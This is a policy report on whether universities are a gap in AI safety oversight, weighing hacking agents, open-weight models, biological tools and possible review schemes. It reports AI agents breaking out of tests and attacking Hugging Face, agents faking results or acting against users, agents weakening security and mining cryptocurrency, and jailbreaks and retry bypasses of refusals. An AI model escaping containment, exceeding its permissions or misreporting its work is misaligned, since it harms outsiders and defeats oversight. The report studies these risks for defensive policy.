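In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as a coordinated hack lasting several days. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

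OpenAI had a safety framework, specialist staff and far more money for security than any university computing centre. Its agents still got out during an internal test, the stage at which labs' rules tend to be loosest. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees had seen the danger, but executives failed to act on their warnings. A university adviser could make the same mistake by ignoring a worried student.

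Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

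These cases don't prove that labs are more careless than universities. Labs run more agents, and more capable ones, so they have more chances for an accident. They also look harder for misbehaviour, while a university might never notice a small escape from a student's job.

OpenAI's response was also more thorough than most universities could manage. It let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days, and both they and the company published reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says the company has still not disclosed everything. If the student's agent attacked a stranger, her university would probably investigate, but its IT staff and lawyers might have no experience with AI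 agents.

### The student's project in both places

Suppose a lab employee proposed the student's project, with the same 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, isolated test environment and plan to publish everything. Anthropic's and Google's frameworks contain little about how managers approve individual experiments, so some of the outcomes below for the lab are guesses.

| Checkpoint | At the student's university | At a frontier lab |
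|---|---|---|
| Idea | Passes if her adviser agrees | Passes if a manager agrees |
| Funding | Passes, because her adviser already has a grant | Passes if the team has the budget |
| Ethics board | Passes, because the project has no participants | Passes for the same reason, if the lab has a board at all |
| Dual-use or capability rules | Passes, because the American rules cover biology | Google or OpenAI might question its hacking ability |
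| Computing time | Passes; in Britain, a reviewer might raise an ethical question | Passes, since the project is small |
| Training run | Passes at most clusters, but Arizona's ban on autonomous agents could stop it | Passes, probably with questions about the test environment |
| Storing the model | Passes with ordinary passwords and file permissions | Passes with stricter limits on access |
| Paper | A conference could question or reject it | The company could question or stop it before submission |
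| Releasing the agent | Passes, because she can upload it herself | Probably stopped, or limited to users the company trusts |

Google's capability rules might not block the release of the student's agent. A model reaches the company's hacking threshold only if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm "at severe scale". GLM-5.1, the open-weight model in the ExploitGym test, turned very few flaws into working attacks. Retraining could improve the student's model a lot, but the model might still help criminals rob small businesses without reaching that threshold. Under Google's framework, a model below every threshold is an acceptable risk to release. Google also has other safety rules, and a launch committee could reject the agent for ordinary reasons, such as the company's reputation.

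During training, the university and a lab differ mainly in who is watching. A lab's security staff would be more likely to know that the agent existed and to recognise its traffic if it escaped, and they could insist on testing the barriers around it before training began. At the university, the adviser might do all this, but if nobody thought of it, the job would start as soon as the GPUs were free. In both places, the agent could make its 100,000 attempts before anyone had to decide whether the finished model was too dangerous to release.

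The biggest difference is at release. The company would own the model, so the employee could not upload the weights without permission. The company could run the agent on its own machines, offer it to established security teams and cut off anyone who misused it. The student could choose a similar arrangement, but nobody would require her to.

A company can also withhold too much. It could hold back the employee's paper along with the agent because the results were embarrassing or useful to a competitor. Criminals could still retrain the same open-weight model, and defenders would have no published evidence of how well the retraining works.

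## Is academia a meaningful gap in AI safety oversight?

The student could take her hacking agent from an idea to a public download without anyone outside her research group asking whether it was dangerous, so universities have a gap in their rules. How much the gap matters depends on what gets released without such a check and whether people who want to do harm could get the same thing elsewhere.

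### The case that it is a gap

Few of the people who handle a university project have to consider misuse. US federal rules direct ethics boards to ignore it, NAIRR's reviewers have no criterion for it, and the strictest dual-use policy covers biology but not purely computational models.

Academic projects also tend to end in an open release, which nobody can undo. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that openly releasing models with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". AISI and Papadatos are talking mainly about companies, but academic releases are just as permanent.

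Dangerous abilities are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year. In an October 2026 study, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An earlier version, GLM-5.1, had succeeded on only four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A student could now afford to do work like the Firefox study.

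The risks from small projects can also add up. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* makes this argument about biology, where AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments and may therefore raise the total number of accidents. It raises concerns about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the edge of the safety rules or outside them. A computer science group with no safety staff is in a similar position.

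Small risks can add up across many projects. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 projects each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. A reviewer looking at any one project would see very little risk.

### The case that it is not

Universities don't build the most capable models or most of the best open-weight ones. In Epoch AI's data on the gap between open and closed models, the open ones come mostly from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, though Tsinghua University shares credit for one, GLM-4.6. Lawfare argues that freely available models are already "extremely useful" for many parts of a cyberattack. A criminal who can download one of those has little reason to look for a weaker model from a university.

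Academics also find problems that developers have missed, such as dangerous knowledge that remains in biological models after filtering. According to AISI, some safety research requires access to a model's weights, so open release helps people looking for flaws as well as those exploiting them.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

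New rules could drive useful work away, a concern Gronvall raised about restrictions on H5N1 research. An AI researcher who faced a slow or unpredictable review could rent chips privately, join a company that keeps its results secret, or choose a safer subject. Rules for universities alone would also leave companies free to release the same kind of model. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models.

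The amount of work lost would depend on what the check involves. Stanford's survey of researchers has limits, but it suggests that a short, predictable review would not drive many people out of a field.

### What attackers use

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises a post about the tools behind them, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers take a publicly available framework, a program that directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in, and connect it to a model. They use either what the agency calls "cheap, capable open models" or a commercial model, which they reach through someone who illegally resells access.

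The frameworks' developers intended them for red teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It said the frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

It singled out a framework called ARTEX. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that a Chinese cybersecurity engineer released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. It works with almost any language model, including Claude and GPT. The FBI found that attackers most often connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable and had no obvious safeguards once an attacker described the job as security testing. Some break-ins took under three hours from choosing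 a target to gaining privileged access. Amazon found groups stealing credentials for AI services and using the stolen accounts to search for more credentials.

The engineer took ARTEX off GitHub in October and disowned the attacks, but other people were still distributing copies in late November, according to Cox's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026).

ARTEX supports both sides of the argument. An individual engineer built it, and neither Greig nor Cox mentions a university, so stricter rules for universities would probably not have stopped it. But the student plans to do roughly the same thing as the engineer, who built an agent for security testing and posted it publicly. Within about two months, criminals and government-backed hackers were using it, and the engineer could not take it back.

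Evidence about attackers is also incomplete. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open ones to avoid its monitoring. Investigators can usually identify the tool used in an attack more easily than the source of its ideas. Someone who borrowed a training method from an academic paper might leave no sign of it.

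The Zurich experiment is the clearest harm from academic AI research described so far, but nobody has reported a death or a large loss from it. Zheng and colleagues described near misses with coding agents on Harvard's cluster, but no attack on outsiders. Cox, Greig and Martin trace none of the autumn's attacks to a university's own model or tool. Z.ai, whose GLM models also work with ARTEX, began as a Tsinghua spin-off but is now a company. This record suggests that academia is not a leading source of harm today, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters, which could be missing because none has happened yet.

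### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because it determines what a criminal could get without any academic's help. AISI measured it with two kinds of hacking test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

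The second used simulated computer networks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the models might do worse against real ones.

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
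|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't show that the lag is growing, because the two organisations used different tests, and models can be better at some subjects than others. On AISI's own tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 and had since shrunk.

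A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in May was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model released in July, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest frontier models, according to Aspen Digital.

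Attackers don't always need the best model, though. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse at these exercises, but someone attacking thousands of poorly protected companies could reasonably choose it.

The student's agent starts from a model that criminals can also download, so any extra danger comes from her retraining. If the retraining made the agent as good at hacking as today's best closed models, releasing it would give everyone an ability they might otherwise have had to wait four to seven months for. Defenders would lose that time, which AISI describes as time for them to prepare using the best closed models.

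### Three tests for a meaningful gap

A gap in academic oversight is meaningful if the work could cause serious harm, if academia adds to the danger that would exist anyway, and if a check would reduce it. Serious harm here means deaths, lasting injuries, large financial losses or the failure of services that many people rely on. A gap has to meet all three conditions, so it makes sense to multiply them:

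harm prevented = possible harm × share that would not have happened anyway × share a check would stop

Suppose criminals use a released university agent in 100 break-ins, but without it would have carried out 90 of them with ARTEX. A check that prevented half of the other ten would stop five of the 100 break-ins.

Suppose a university agent escapes during training and breaks into 100 computers. The existence of ARTEX makes no difference to those victims, because nobody set out to attack them. A check that prevented half of the break-ins would protect 50 computers. The argument that universities lag behind companies is therefore strong for misuse but almost irrelevant to accidents.

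### General-purpose models

Universities' general-purpose models are not currently a meaningful gap. Criminals who want to cause serious harm with a model can already download better ones from companies. A check would also reveal little new, since training a model like Apertus requires months of help from the people who run the supercomputer.

This could change sooner than the size of universities' clusters suggests. The Swiss universities used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Apertus. That is more than Epoch AI estimates for three Chinese open-weight models released since December 2025: DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴), GLM-4.7 (4.4 × 10²⁴) and Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴). The universities therefore had enough computing power for a competitive open-weight model, but presumably lacked some of the companies' methods, data and specialised staff, or spent less on experiments before the main run.

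Methods and staff can move to universities, as Tsinghua's part in GLM-4.6 suggests. But a university's model would give criminals little they didn't already have unless it was more capable than the open-weight models companies release. Matching today's frontier two years from now would not be enough, because the companies' open models will have improved too.

### Retrained open-weight models

Retrained models are a meaningful gap in oversight only when the retraining adds a dangerous ability, and most retraining does not. A hospital researcher who retrains a model to summarise medical notes does not make it more useful to a criminal, and reviewing every such project would waste a lot of time.

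Even removing a model's safeguards may add little risk. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. An academic who published a version that never refused would save attackers little effort.

Teaching a model a new skill is different, especially if it takes rare data or long practice. A skilled criminal group could repeat the student's €12,000 training run. But the FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. These people could not train an agent themselves, though many could download and use one.

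A check before training would catch some of these projects, but a researcher could avoid it by renting chips from a cloud company. A check before release looks more promising, because most academics want to publish under their own names and have a reputation to protect. It would still not stop someone determined to upload the weights.

### Biological AI tools

Biological AI tools are a meaningful gap because the worst outcome could be so severe, although McCluskey (2026) writes in *Universities are underused national security assets in the AI era* that the misuse of AI to create biological weapons "has not yet materialised". McCluskey, who is developing sensors for airborne pathogens, argues that governments should see universities as a source of protection.

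The best experimental evidence on whether language models help beginners is also fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

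Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference could have been due to chance. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. More importantly, they tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. One common problem was that the models suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which better models should do less often.

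The trial also provides little evidence about the tools that universities build, because it tested general-purpose chatbots with beginners. Specialised tools for designing proteins or genomes matter more to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the participants lacked.

Academia clearly adds to the oversight gap here, since university groups developed many of the leading tools. A check before release could identify the few tools that need safeguards and keep the most dangerous data out of them. Retraining can weaken that protection, but an attacker would still have to complete the laboratory work, so even a partial barrier is worth having.

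### Hacking agents

The case that academia is an oversight gap is strongest for hacking agents, because people already use similar tools to do serious damage. Attackers have used one such tool, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals and governments, and the NCSC expects AI-assisted attacks to keep growing.

The same attacks also show why many academic agents would add little risk. Anyone can already find ARTEX and several competing frameworks, so another of similar quality would hardly matter. An agent that succeeded far more often or was harder to detect would matter. According to Martin, the NCSC considers today's frameworks noisy and easy to spot, but warns that this could change if future ones are built for stealth. An academic who trained an agent to avoid detection and posted the weights would take away one of the defenders' few advantages.

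There are good reasons to keep doing this research. The NCSC's chief executive says AI is helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux project alone patched more than a thousand in a month. If universities stopped building hacking agents, defenders would lose some of that help, while criminals would keep their tools.

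But a check could reduce the danger without stopping the research. During training, the most urgent question is whether the agent can reach the internet, as the agents in AISI's own exercise could. An isolated network would protect outsiders no matter how capable ARTEX already was. Before release, the question is whether the agent can do anything that freely available tools can't. If it can, restricting access to the weights could keep it from many of the people who would misuse it.

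### Persuasion experiments

For persuasion experiments, the gap is more in enforcement than in coverage. Ethics committees already cover this kind of research, but Zurich's could only advise. Academia is responsible for all the harm its own experiments do to participants, since members of the Reddit forum would not have encountered the fake trauma counsellor if the Zurich researchers had not run their experiment there.

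The harm in Zurich was also well below this report's threshold for serious harm. A larger experiment could exceed it, for example by misleading many voters just before an election or by giving dangerous medical advice to people who thought it came from a doctor. An ethics board should be able to recognise either risk from the study plan.

Boards don't cover the separate question of whether a study's findings could be misused. The Zurich study seems to have added little to that risk. Neither profiling users nor retraining a model clearly improved on the team's generic AI comments, so someone who wanted to manipulate a forum could have done about as well with an existing model and without the university's help.

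### Autonomous research agents

Some AI agents plan and run experiments on their own, and a few try to improve AI systems, possibly including themselves. Universities are a meaningful gap in oversight for accidents with these agents, but probably not for the more extreme danger that an AI will improve itself until people can no longer control it.

That extreme outcome would most likely need a very capable model and many chips, and frontier labs have far better models and far more chips than universities. An academic might discover a better way for models to improve themselves, which a lab could then apply on a larger scale. But reviewers would struggle to foresee such a discovery, and the labs are looking for the same methods with much bigger budgets, so a university check would probably make little difference.

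An AI research agent can cause an accident without any breakthrough in AI. It has to run commands, react to errors and try again, often while nobody is watching. Agents at Harvard weakened security, and one at Alibaba mined cryptocurrency. If a university agent does similar damage to outsiders, they are no less harmed because companies have better agents. Limiting what agents can access could prevent much of this damage, and would restrict research far less than a complete ban.

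However, a review that covers only AI research would miss many of these agents. Coding agents are already common on Harvard's cluster, and a chemist or an economist can give an agent too much access as easily as a computer scientist can.

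## What could universities do better, and at what cost?

In a few minutes, a university could ask the student whether her agent can reach the internet while it trains and who will be able to download it afterwards. Her answers would reveal most of the danger in the project. It is harder to decide who should read the answers, what they may do about them, and how to avoid wasting the time of researchers whose work is harmless.

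### A biosafety committee for AI

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes that universities set up committees to review AI research, modelled on their biosafety committees. Each would have at least seven members, including AI experts and someone from outside the university, and about as much power as the university's other review committees. It would judge only the risk of harm, not the research methods or the value of AI in general. Researchers would have to describe their system, whether it could reach a network, how they would secure it and how they planned to share the results.

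Jordan adapts biology's four risk groups to AI, and the amount of review would depend on a project's risk. A classroom demonstration on a computer without a network would be exempt, and researchers would only have to notify the committee of projects in the lowest group. Projects in the second group would need the committee's approval, and the riskiest would also go to a federal committee. That federal committee would advise on any self-correcting AI system running in a "minimally controlled, networked" environment, which could include the student's agent if she left its internet connection open.

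The risk groups are out of date. They are mostly based on how much a system interferes with people's ability to make decisions, so autocorrect software that weakens users' grammar is in the second group and would need approval. None of the examples is a hacking tool. Jordan also wants a separate dual-use declaration, which might cover the student's agent, but a committee set up today would do better to sort projects by dangerous abilities, as frontier labs do.

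AI safety committees would also need many experts. The National Institutes of Health had 1,362 registered biosafety committees in September 2019. Giving each of their institutions a seven-person AI committee would take more than 9,500 people.

### A question on the computing form

A cheaper option is to add a short question about misuse to applications for computing time and have experts read only the flagged applications. The allocation programme or campus computing centre would run the check. Most can already refuse a project but do not ask about its dangers.

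The wording matters a great deal. Misuse came up in 61% of Stanford's projects, so a university that asked "Could anyone misuse this?" might flag hundreds of harmless ones. It would do better to ask about facts that the researcher already knows:

- Will the project train or equip a system to break into computers?
- Will it help to design or alter a pathogen or toxin?
- Will an AI agent run commands while connected to the internet?
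- Will you release a model that can do any of these things?

The student would have to answer yes to the first and last questions, so an expert would review her project before it started. The form would also catch careful researchers who had not thought about the danger. It would miss people who lied or rented chips elsewhere. Professors who buy their own nodes might never fill in an application, but a university could put the same questions on the annual renewal of every cluster account.

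### What screening would cost

As a rough illustration, suppose a university has 1,000 AI projects a year, the form flags 3% of them, and each flagged project takes ten hours of expert time. The experts would spend 300 hours a year, or about eight working weeks. If each form took ten minutes to fill in, researchers would spend another 167 hours in total.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on which projects the form flags. Suppose ten of the 1,000 projects are dangerous enough to need changes and the form flags eight of them. The other 22 flags are then false alarms, and the university spends 37.5 expert hours for each dangerous project it catches. The table shows how the result changes if these further assumptions are wrong.

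| Scenario | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Expert hours | Hours per dangerous project flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 of 10 | 22 | 300 | 37.5 |
| More missed cases | 5 of 10 | 22 | 270 | 54 |
| More false alarms | 8 of 10 | 99 | 1,070 | 134 |
| Danger is rarer | 1 of 1 | 29 | 300 | 300 |

A form that misses more of the dangerous projects takes up fewer expert hours, so a university that judged its system by those hours alone could prefer a worse one. False alarms increase the hours needed. If the form flagged 10% of harmless projects, the university would need 1,070 hours, or it would have to cut each review to under three hours, and rushed experts would miss dangers that the form had caught.

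The experts will make mistakes too. If they fix or stop three-quarters of the dangerous projects they see, they will deal with six of the ten in the starting case.

Auditing unflagged projects would find few dangerous ones for the time it takes. In the starting case, two of the 970 unflagged projects are dangerous. Auditing a quarter of the 970, the upper limit in the American biology policy, would take about 243 hours a year at one hour per project. Even if the auditors never made a mistake, they would find one dangerous project every two years on average. Audits may still be worth doing because people are less likely to lie if someone might check.

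### Human approval for AI agents

A form filled in before the work starts can't cover everything an AI agent will do, and some agents now control laboratory equipment. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) describe cloud laboratories, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers send in as code. One language-model agent learned such a laboratory's programming language from the documentation and used it to run chemical reactions from start to finish. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) warns that these systems could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

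Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that cloud laboratories and ethics boards should, at a minimum, require a person's explicit, logged approval before an AI system starts a physical experiment, does anything irreversible, or releases an agent that can modify itself. Cloud laboratories are better suited to enforce this because they can refuse to run an experiment, while an American ethics board has no authority over a chemistry project without human subjects.

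This rule would catch an agent that ordered a dangerous synthesis while its user was asleep, and the log would record who approved what. But approval fatigue would be a problem here too. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to design an effective approval system for a working laboratory, and they cite evidence that fluent AI answers can weaken people's critical thinking.

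Universities could reduce the number of approvals by giving an agent more freedom when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend this, but would extend that freedom only as evidence of the agent's reliability builds up. They also want someone to check risky actions against measurements that the agent doesn't control, since an agent can reason well from false information about the laboratory.

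The rule on releases would probably not cover the student's agent, because it cannot modify itself after she finishes training it. A university could extend the rule to any agent trained to attack computers.

### Shared panels

A small university with 50 AI projects a year would have one or two flagged cases, too few to justify keeping a specialist in computer security and another in biology. Twenty such universities could share a panel that handled about 30 cases a year. A group of universities, a funder or a national computing programme could run it, much like the service centres in China's draft rules.

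A review panel shared by several universities would be better at spotting technical mistakes, such as a container that still has a network connection, and would treat similar projects more consistently. But its members would know less about each laboratory and might take longer to reply. Universities might also treat its approval as the end of their responsibility. A panel that collected detailed plans for the most dangerous projects at 20 universities would also be an attractive target for hackers.

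### Conditions on grants and papers

Jimenez and colleagues suggest that funders and institutions could require testing, limits on capabilities and audit logs for any agent with access to hacking tools, chemistry, biological design or automated experiments. A funder could also hold back the last part of a grant until the researchers show that they took the precautions they promised. This would catch broken promises, which a review at the start cannot do, but it would not affect researchers without that funder's money.

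Conferences could also ask researchers to describe the test environment and prove that it was isolated. This would be easier to check than the discussion of harm that conferences mostly ask for now. But unless researchers had to register the experiment in advance, the conference would learn about a faulty test environment only after the agent had run. Researchers could still post a rejected paper and its model online.

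### What existing review has cost

Research on older review systems covers their drawbacks more than their benefits. Jordan summarises complaints that ethics boards and similar committees have become rigid, limited researchers' freedom and added time and expense to grants. Vague definitions of risk have led boards to make very different demands of similar studies. Committees without enough resources or a fair appeals process have frustrated researchers, some of whom then deliberately broke the rules.

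The amount of harm that review prevents is less clear. Jordan notes doubts about whether the main accreditation scheme for animal research improves the animals' treatment, although the scheme seems to ease public concern. An AI review committee could likewise reassure people without preventing any accidents. A university that sets one up should therefore record how many projects the committee changes, what it changes in them, and which problems it misses.

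### The objections

Safety review could restrict academic freedom, because a committee that can refuse dangerous research can also refuse unpopular research by calling it dangerous. In the United States it may also create a legal problem. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. It is less clear whether a trained model counts as speech, but a state university that required permission to publish one could expect a similar lawsuit. The risk is smaller if the committee can only set conditions on how researchers run an experiment, such as using an isolated network, and has no say over what they conclude.

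**Delay.** Stanford's review takes one to two weeks, while the national biology review may take 90 days. Temporary restrictions can last much longer than planned. In January 2012, bird flu researchers agreed to pause their most controversial experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. A doctoral student with a conference deadline could lose a paper to even a few weeks' delay. A university could set a short deadline for the experts and, if they missed it, let the work start on an isolated network while they decided about the release.

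Researchers quickly learn which answers on a safety form avoid further questions. USENIX Security could reject papers without an ethics section, but the requirement didn't show that research had become safer. Answers are harder to fake when someone can check them. For example, cluster staff can test whether a container reaches the internet, but have no way to test whether a researcher has "considered societal impact".

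Few people can judge both how capable a hacking agent is and how well its test environment will contain it, and companies pay those people well. This shortage is probably the most serious practical objection to safety review, because a weak reviewer can approve a dangerous project and make everyone else less careful. Shared panels would help, though they would draw on the same small group of people.

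The paperwork for safety reviews would burden some researchers more than others. A rich university can hire staff to handle it, while a professor at a small college has to do it personally. Within a university, a security research group might have every project flagged, while a translation group might never have one flagged. A standing approval for a test environment that experts have already inspected would spare the security group from starting the review again for each project.

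Researchers who dislike a university's safety rules can take their work to a company or another country, where their rivals will continue in any case. This is a strong objection to banning a whole subject, since the university would lose its expertise and the danger might not fall. It is a weaker objection to a check that takes a week, because few people will change jobs to avoid one. It also matters less for accidents, which a university can prevent on its own machines regardless of what researchers do elsewhere.

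### Protecting researchers who test companies' models

University researchers also find dangerous flaws in companies' models, and the companies can punish them for it under their terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the major developers' terms prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised existing work. Companies might also be able to sue researchers under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copy protection.

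Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond by studying milder problems, delaying their work or sharing results only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who was scared off completely. Many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models because they could download and test them without risking losing an account. The rules may therefore push risky research towards open-weight models, where no company can monitor it.

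The proposed solution combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would also promise not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI.

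Criminals may falsely claim to be researchers. The legal promise deals with this fairly well because it covers only people who obey the law, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. Protecting accounts is harder, since a company has to decide whom to trust before it knows how they will behave. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or NAIRR vouch for researchers. Each institution would get traceable access keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

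### What the labs have offered since

OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the protection's scope was still unclear. In August 2024 Anthropic began testing an invitation-only programme that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks that worked across many topics. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

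Legal protection for people who report flaws remains patchy. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but does not clearly extend the same legal promise to the people who send them.

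OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme in March that pays for reports of safety flaws, including attacks that reliably trick someone's AI agent into leaking private information. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. OpenAI says researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join its biology programme. Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed, but it could also stop academics from publishing their work.

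The broadest offer comes from HackerOne, a company that runs such reward programmes for others. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith testing of its own systems as authorised, waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent, and take no legal action, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. It does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing.

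Company promises can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

The student would still have trouble using a company's best public model. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but it blocks requests for help with exploits and red teaming until it can better limit access to people it trusts. A university that had inspected her test environment could vouch for her. She could then study a hosted model that the company could monitor and switch off, and researchers would have a practical reason to use the university's review. The company would still choose which universities to trust, and Longpre and colleagues worry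 that it might leave out its critics.
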